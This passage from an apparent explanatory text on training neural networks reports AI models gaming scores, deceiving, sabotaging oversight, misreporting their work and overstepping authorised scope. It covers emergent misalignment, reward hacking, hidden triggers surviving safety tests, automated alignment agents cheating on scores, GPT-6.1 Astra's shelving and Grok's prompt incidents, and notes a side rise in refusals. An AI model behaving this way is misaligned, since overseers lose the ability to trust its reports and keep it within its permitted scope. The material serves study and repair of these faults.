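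These percentages also depend on the definition of misbehaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a language model scores answers from 0 to 100, and any coherent answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Wang and colleagues were stricter, counting an answer only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Comparing a model with its own controls therefore makes more sense than comparing it with a model from another study.

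### Why the misbehaviour spreads

The insecure-code examples don't determine how the model should answer questions about history or medicine. They are consistent with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, and also with a broadly malicious one. This is another case of underspecification, which leaves open why training so often produces the broader change.

Wang and colleagues studied this effect in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misbehaviour.

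One of these features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. These experiments are better evidence that the feature affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

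They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening a villain feature, because this makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable, but it also makes other villainous answers more probable. This would explain the result of the control with legitimate requests. An ordinary helpful assistant would write insecure code for a security class, so training can lower the loss without strengthening a villain feature much.

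A reasoning model, o3-mini, also began to misbehave more broadly when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers in four areas. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the broad change was probably easy to reach from what the model had already learned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

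The persona explanation needs some qualification. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Training a model on villainous answers to users seems to affect its behaviour more than training it on text about villains.

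In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which test questions would bring out bad answers afterwards, so the starting model matters as well as the training examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Both accounts could be true alongside Wang's explanation.

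This problem can also arise without training on bad advice, when a model learns reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment increased when models began reward hacking, but not in runs where they never learned it. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main measure of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

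### What a clean test can hide

The damage seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

But tests like these use ordinary questions, and Dubiński and colleagues suspected that the misbehaviour might persist in contexts resembling the bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with good chat answers. They then asked both models the same questions twice, once as in the standard test and once with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python text.

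| Share of insecure code in training | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | standard | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Like ordinary prompts in the goblin network, the good chat answers taught the models to behave well by default, but a cue could still trigger the misbehaviour, even if it only loosely resembled the bad training examples. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish, the model answered standard questions safely but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

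Training on good answers after the bad ones worked better. With 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell to about 0.4% even with the Python prompt, though the original model's rate was zero.

The control with legitimate requests also looked worse under closer testing. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

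Some developers use a related remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. They leave the instruction out afterwards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, this kept the misalignment of reward-hacking models close to that of models that never learned to hack. Dubiński and colleagues found that some prompts can still trigger misaligned answers after this training. When they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant, even a later prompt calling it direct and honest could have this effect. The problem was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one such test on GPT-4.1, repeating the training prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6%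 for a version trained on another model's answers.

These experiments used small, deliberately bad datasets, but ordinary post-training also combines many datasets that have quirks. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found unintended habits in leading models from four companies. For instance, a model might reject a true statement because the question came in a particular format. Developers can easily overlook the patterns in the data that lead to such habits.

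### Good behaviour spreads too

If training a model on bad advice about cars can affect its answers about money, training it on good advice about health might improve its answers on other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with their fifteen traits. They trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by conversations about the traits.

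They compared the models on 53 tests that other researchers had developed separately or that OpenAI already used, including tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model with trait training did better on 44 of the tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

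In a stricter experiment, the added 5% concerned only health, and the tests covered other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests. In one test, the model could pass a coding task only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement for training that involved no code, though the score is still low.

Another control shows that the reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding good traits significantly improved scores on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

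As a side effect, the training made the model refuse more often. It refused 2.7% of requests in everyday chats, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. More refusals can raise a safety score without making any answer better, so Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on cases where neither had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. On 16 tests based on real users' conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the average for all 53. The 3.6-point gain may be a better guide to what users would notice.

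Harmful fine-tuning also affected the trained model less. After training on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't had reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show that the good traits were responsible, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

### Automated repair

When a test can measure a fault, AI agents can search for training that reduces it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to work on, one at a time, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and made-up claims. The agents tried to repair small open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Olmo 3 7B. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model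 for about 30 minutes on one GPU and checked the score.

A method's score on each test is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If training raises a model's result from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1, the method scores 0.25. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. An agent couldn't do well by improving on one test alone, because a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Less extreme differences lower it too, so scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.3 but a geometric mean of about 0.25. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

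For all ten faults, the best-scoring method improved results on another test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. They reduced the faults without removing them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents' best methods also did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it benefited from luck as well as repeated trials, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

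Repairing one fault can make another worse. For example, consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. So when Chen and colleagues worked on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent address all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been trying to raise this audit score, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour.

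Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Tasks without a reliable test pose a harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice. The goblins are a mild example, because an agent would have had no score to improve until a researcher asked for a count of them.

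### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still have trouble getting several kinds of good behaviour at once from the newest models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do.

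According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Both changes might have come from training it to persist, since a model that works around every obstacle may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this or published another cause, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

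This time the tests caught the problem before release, which they had not done with GPT-4o. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI plans to correct the behaviour with more reinforcement learning, which will have to reward staying within scope without making the model lazy again.

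## Can one response be corrected without disturbing the rest?

Correcting one response usually disturbs some others, because the training also changes the responses to inputs that overlap with the corrected one. Engineers can limit the disturbance by training on old examples too, restricting which weights may change, or rewriting a few weights directly. They can also leave the weights alone and adjust the network's activations or instructions.

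### Why a correction spreads

The cause is easiest to see in a single unit whose output equals its net input. Write a·b for the number one gets by multiplying each value in input a by the matching value in input b and adding up the products. A delta-rule step on input a adds learning rate × error × a to the weights, so the output for another input b changes by

learning rate × error × (a·b)

In the first section's worked example, a was (1, 0.5), the learning rate was 0.1 and the error was 0.6. If b = (1, 0), a·b is 1, so the output for b moves from 0.20 to 0.26. If b = (−0.5, 1), a·b is 0, so the output for b stays at 0.30. When activations are never negative, a·b is 0 only if the two inputs share no active unit.

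Generalisation depends on the same overlap. If (1, 0) was also supposed to give a higher output, the step on a improved that response too. The formula is the same whether or not we want the change to spread to other responses, which is why the 1988 book *Perspectives in Memory Research* counts interference, especially between related items, among the severe limits of simple linear networks.

An engineer can protect one response while correcting another, but the correction must then come from the remaining weights, which can change other responses more. Suppose the output for (1, 0) must stay at 0.2. That fixes the first weight at 0.2, so the second has to rise from 0.4 to 1.6 before (1, 0.5) gives 1. The output for (0, 1) also rises to 1.6, whereas ordinary training would have taken it only to 0.64. Protecting both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would fix both weights and make the correction impossible.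 A large network has far more weights to adjust, but also far more responses to protect.

### Sums that erased other sums

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the problem could become. They first trained a network on the 17 sums containing a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned these thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 sums containing a 2.

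Within five rounds of the new training, the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15. These figures presumably leave out 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appear in both sets. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old knowledge in such networks, but many had described the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot the first pairs abruptly.

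A score of zero can exaggerate how much a network has forgotten. The usual test counted a response as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its target. Networks that failed this test could often relearn the old responses very quickly, so some of the old knowledge was still in the weights. French adds that later work found cases where the forgetting was more severe.

According to McLaren (1993), in *APECS*, a network that alternated between two lists learned both perfectly, so the failure did not mean that the network was too small for both lists. McCloskey and Cohen's network was no longer trained on the first list, so its loss did not penalize changes that ruined the old answers.

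### Protecting old responses

The simplest remedy is therefore to mix old examples into the new training. If the unit above trains alternately on (1, 0.5) with a wanted output of 1 and on (1, 0) with a wanted output of 0.2, it ends with weights of 0.2 and 1.6, the values calculated above. But this protects only the responses that the old examples cover, and a developer who downloads a model may not have its training data.

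Another approach is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a term to the loss:

new loss + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is estimated from how sharply the old outputs change when that weight changes. For the old input (1, 0), the importances are 1 and 0, so the penalty discourages changes to the first weight and leaves the second free to change.

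The method works less well when an old response depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the old input is (1, 1), with an output of 0.6, and both weights now have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training on (1, 0.5) ends at an output of 0.73 instead of the target of 1, and the old output rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Weights of 1.4 and −0.8 would have given both responses exactly, but the penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalizes even combinations of changes that leave the old output the same.

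A developer can also freeze all the original weights and train a small added component. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two thin matrices with a shared side of 8 contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. Removing them restores the old network exactly, but while they are in place they affect the response to almost every input, so freezing the original weights doesn't prevent interference. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but kept more of the network's earlier abilities.

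Some early researchers reduced the overlap. French made each input activate only a few hidden units, so that different inputs shared fewer weights. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn, but networks with such sparse codes generalised less well. A more promising finding was that in subjects with a regular structure, such as language, a network first trained on a random sample could learn further examples without catastrophic interference, because they resembled those it had already learned.

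### What language models forget

Pre-training gives language models that kind of start, but fine-tuning can still damage their existing abilities. Several recent experiments suggest that the damage is smaller when the model trains on answers it wrote itself (on-policy data), as it does in reinforcement learning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic tasks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new task. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model as it trains, rather than to other parts of the method, such as the penalty that many versions impose for moving away from the original model.

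A lower learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting, so *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the best trade-offs each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different hyperparameters. With supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks. On science questions and software tool use, the model kept some of its old abilities at first, then lost them rapidly as its accuracy on the new task rose.

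Forgetting in these experiments closely followed the KL divergence, a measure of how far fine-tuning had moved the model's output probabilities. This helps explain the advantage of on-policy data. A model can usually solve a new task in many ways, and rewarding some of its own answers favours ways that were already fairly probable, while training it to copy answers from another source may require large changes in how it writes.

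Changes in the outputs may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the task faster than reinforcement learning did, but disrupted more of the attention components behind its earlier abilities. The result comes from one small model and one kind of task.

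Developers can get some of this benefit without reinforcement learning. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take a small number of old prompts, have the current model answer them, keep the answers that score well and mix these into the next round of fine-tuning. They argue that the benefit comes mainly from using the model's own answers. But replaying its low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original examples, so the quality of the answers matters too.

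Reinforcement learning can still have wide side effects, as it did when it spread the goblins and when rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers led to wider misbehaviour. Training that preserves old abilities doesn't necessarily confine a new habit to the prompts where it belongs.

### Rewriting one fact

Retraining a network to correct a single wrong fact seems excessive. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues presented ROME (rank-one model editing), which instead calculates a change to one weight matrix of a language model.

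They first used a method called causal tracing to look for the fact in the network. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The researchers saved all its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a different saved activation, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Restoring activations from feedforward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last word of the subject's name.

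ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a memory. The subject produces a list of activations k, the key, and the matrix turns it into a value, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that k produces v. For any other key k₂, the value changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap. It corresponds to a·b in the single unit. The matrix C, computed from a sample of ordinary text, makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys use.

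When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answers, the model preferred the new answer for every edited prompt and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also taught the new answers but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

MEMIT, their next method, spreads many edits over several layers. It put 10,000 new facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts. But accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, so the total disturbance was no longer small.

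These tests didn't check whether an edit also changed the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that it is in France and that nearby street signs are in French. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences with 5,000 edits, and found that editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, often changed the answer without changing what the model inferred from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

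In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited repeatedly forgot gradually at first, then collapsed. They later traced some of ROME's sudden collapses to an inconsistency in its code that they could fix. Another method, AlphaEdit, restricts each edit to directions that leave a large sample of old keys unaffected. This is the matrix version of changing only the second weight to protect (1, 0). It likewise protects only what the sample covers.

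### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues questioned whether ROME's success confirmed that causal tracing had found where the model stored its facts. They pointed out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one, or that edits work better where tracing gives a stronger signal.

In tests, the tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. Edits often worked well in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the layer an edit changed predicted its success far better than the tracing result for that fact did. Tracing helped slightly with one variant of the task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

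The two findings can both be true. Causal tracing identifies activations that carry a fact when the model works normally. An edit can succeed anywhere it can override the answer, including a layer before or after the one that normally supplies the fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the objection to edits of activations. In its example, the best edits at randomly chosen places in a model could work as well as training the whole model, so a successful edit did not show that the edited part controlled truthfulness. Phillip Guo and colleagues had a more hopeful result in 2024. Their edits were harder to undo, and held up better under changes of wording, when they targeted the layers that look up a fact than when they targeted places chosen by tracing the output. Locating a fact may therefore help, depending on the method and on whether the aim is a quick change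 or a lasting one.

### Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, the steering vector, to its activations while it runs. An engineer can compute the vector by taking the average activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (1, 0). The engineer then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at every word.

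Adding the vector leaves the weights unchanged, and removing it restores the old behaviour. But the simplest kind of vector is the same for every prompt. In a single linear unit, it would shift the output by the same amount for every input, including inputs that don't overlap with the corrected one, whose outputs a delta-rule step would not have changed.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. *AxBench* also tested how well some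 of the methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Changing answers (0–2) | Detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
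| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from a network's activations. It detected concepts nearly as well as any other method but was almost useless for steering. As with the finding about facts, a direction that can be used to detect a concept is not necessarily a good one for changing the answer.

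With every method, increasing the strength of a steering vector made answers follow the request less well. An engineer therefore has to tune the strength, and Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept. Their test suits prompting, because it is easy to ask a model in words to mention a topic, and these models had already learned to follow instructions. The methods might rank differently if the task were to remove a subtle bad habit.

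The low score for sparse autoencoders partly reflected poor labels for their features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature. The best matches steered the larger Gemma model almost as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. However, each run filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and label. An engineer who needs to correct a particular behaviour may not find a suitable feature.

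### Repairs in the system prompt

A system prompt is a natural first repair because a developer can change it within minutes and reverse the change by deleting a sentence. OpenAI used one to curb GPT-4o's flattery before restoring the old model, and another to curb Codex's habit of mentioning goblins. Changing the prompt leaves the weights as they were, so the underlying habit remains. Because the prompt precedes every conversation, a badly chosen sentence can affect all of them.

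Several times in 2025, attempts to change particular responses from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, affected other responses too. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't publish the added wording, but it promised to publish its prompts from then on and to stop employees from changing them without review.

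In early July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a different change. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. They stayed active for 16 hours. The language model itself hadn't changed. xAI tested the instructions separately and in combination, and identified three that were responsible. One told Grok to say things as they are and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect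 the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

By xAI's account, the three instructions together led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to echo hateful posts in the same thread, though none of them mentions Hitler or asks for hatred. The instruction about tone would probably be harmless in reply to a friendly question. Its effect depended on the post, the other instructions and what the model had learned in training, none of which appears in the instruction itself.

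xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes closely, pointed out that the sentence about political correctness doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That could be because the faulty code added it from somewhere else. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, considers it likely that Grok's training and the material it collects also contributed. The deliberate change of early July may have played a part too, since the two sets of instructions pushed in a similar direction.

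Grok 4, released that same week, needed more repairs. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison records that xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to reach its own view independently of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and soon had to append "even when asked". This is also tuning by hand, though xAI was adjusting sentences rather than learning rates. xAI evidently didn't consider it a complete repair, because The Decoder (2025) quotes a note in the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

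Instructions can also fail to change behaviour in the way their writers want. The Decoder reports that the New York Times asked different versions of Grok the same political questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

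## Does building a working network show that its builders understand it?

Building a working network shows that its builders know how to train one. They may still not know why the training worked, what computation the finished network carries out, or how it will respond to an unusual input. Researchers have explained in detail how a few small trained networks work. They have also explained some parts of language models, but only a little of what these large models do.

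### Four things to understand

| What one can understand | How one can show it |
|---|---|
| The design and the training rule | write a program that trains the network |
| Why training works | predict how a change in the training will alter the result |
| The computation of the trained network | describe its steps, and predict what removing a part will do |
| The response to a new input | state the output before running the network |

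People can understand some things about a network without understanding others. Rumelhart and colleagues knew the design of their symmetry network and worked out from the finished weights how it computed its answers, so they could predict its answer for all 64 input patterns. But the weights didn't show why training had produced weight sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, when 1 : 3 : 9 would also have worked. McCoy and colleagues knew the design and training data of their 100 copies of BERT, and could predict each copy's score on ordinary sentences to within about a percentage point. But they had to test the copies to find out which ones followed the word-overlap shortcut.

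### Is a network a theory?

In the 1990s, psychologists disagreed about whether a network that behaves like people explains anything about people. Michael McCloskey, one of the two psychologists who ran the experiment with the forgotten sums, argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. A programmer needs a theory before simulating it on a computer, but a modeller can train a network to read words aloud without knowing how reading works. McCloskey compared networks with the animals that biologists study in place of humans. A researcher can damage or retrain a network in ways that are impossible with a person, but still has to find out what happens inside it.

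His main example was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's 1989 word-reading network. Seidenberg replied in 1993. According to Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories, which organise the results of experiments on one task, from explanatory theories, which derive such results from a few general principles that have support elsewhere. He regarded the principles as the theory and the network as a way of working out their consequences. The reading network supported the claim that a single mechanism can pronounce regular words, exceptions and made-up words, whereas most earlier accounts had used two mechanisms.

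In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), Green objected that the individual parts of a network have no particular function. By contrast, each of Mendel's genes accounts for a trait, and a grammar program may have a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases, with clear consequences if it is removed. A network would probably do just as well without its unit 123. And if a network with 326 units matches human behaviour, it doesn't follow that the mind has 326 of anything, because 325 or 350 units might have worked too.

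Green imagined a historian who trains a network to predict which uprisings turn into revolutions. The network has 72 hidden units between the inputs, such as the state of the economy, and the possible outcomes. It predicts very well, but unless the historian can interpret those units, he has learned very little about revolutions. Green thought connectionists could avoid this problem only by treating their units as literal models of neurons. Most were reluctant, partly because a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, and few neurons in mammals do both.

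Goldsmith answered that scientists put forward theories, and that networks are tools for developing and testing them. In his best example, David Plaut and Tim Shallice studied a network that, when damaged, made the same mixture of errors as people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. They varied the network's layout, the training procedure and the way they scored its answers, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. In all the versions, the network's activity settled into a stable pattern for each word's meaning. The claim that reading works this way could turn out to be false, and it doesn't depend on how many units the network has.

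The example answers Green's point about arbitrary numbers, but it needed a second round of experiments on a network that already worked. Green accepted that a simulation adds to knowledge once somebody can interpret its inner activity. Neither he nor Goldsmith thought that a working network was enough, but they disagreed about how feasible interpretation was and whether it had to refer to single units.

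*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that suggested a theory. Two researchers trained it to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which requires matching the points in the two images that show the same spot on an object. The trained network relied mainly on negative weights that suppressed false matches, although one would expect it to look for points that match. This gave neuroscientists something specific to look for in the brain.

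### Doing without a theory of the skill

For an engineer, not needing a theory can be an advantage. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, pointed out that programmers could now give a computer a skill without having a theory of it. They had long argued that human experts don't apply such a theory either. On their account, a beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, but a master sees the move without applying rules. If so, programmers who asked experts for their rules were asking for something the experts didn't have.

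The Dreyfuses, a philosopher and an engineer, also saw the drawback. They retell a legend about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network did well, even on photographs kept out of training, but failed completely on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. This story is a legend and can't serve as evidence, but McCoy's BERTs made the same kind of mistake under controlled conditions.

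In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording concluded that trained neural networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge lies in millions of weights. They suggested that neuroscientists might likewise make more progress by studying how brains develop and learn than by describing the finished circuits.

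This is sensible advice about where to start, but the 100 lines of code don't include the training photographs. The same code trained on different pictures produces a different network, so nobody could find the tank network's mistake by reading its code. Even complete information may not be enough. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the complete training history, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

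### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said while accepting an award at machine learning's largest conference that the field had become alchemy. Alchemy had produced useful methods in metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, he said, but alchemists also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He thought machine learning built this way was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care or public debate.

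One of his examples was batch normalisation, a relative of layer normalisation that rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of examples. It makes training much faster. Its inventors had said it does this by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady, and many people repeated this explanation without testing it.

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering had often come before theory, since people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also said that the demand for theory had led most researchers to abandon neural networks for a decade, even though the networks worked.

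In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping the distributions of layer inputs steady. They added random noise after the normalising step, which made the distributions less steady than in an ordinary network, and training was still fast. Engineers had been using a method that worked while being wrong about why it worked. This supports LeCun's argument that useful methods can come before the theory that explains them. It also supports Rahimi, who had mainly asked for more simple experiments like this one.

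### What theory can now explain

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging. Like LeCun, they cite steam engines and aeroplanes, but they concede that work with large models "remains more alchemy than science". The progress they describe mostly concerns why training works.

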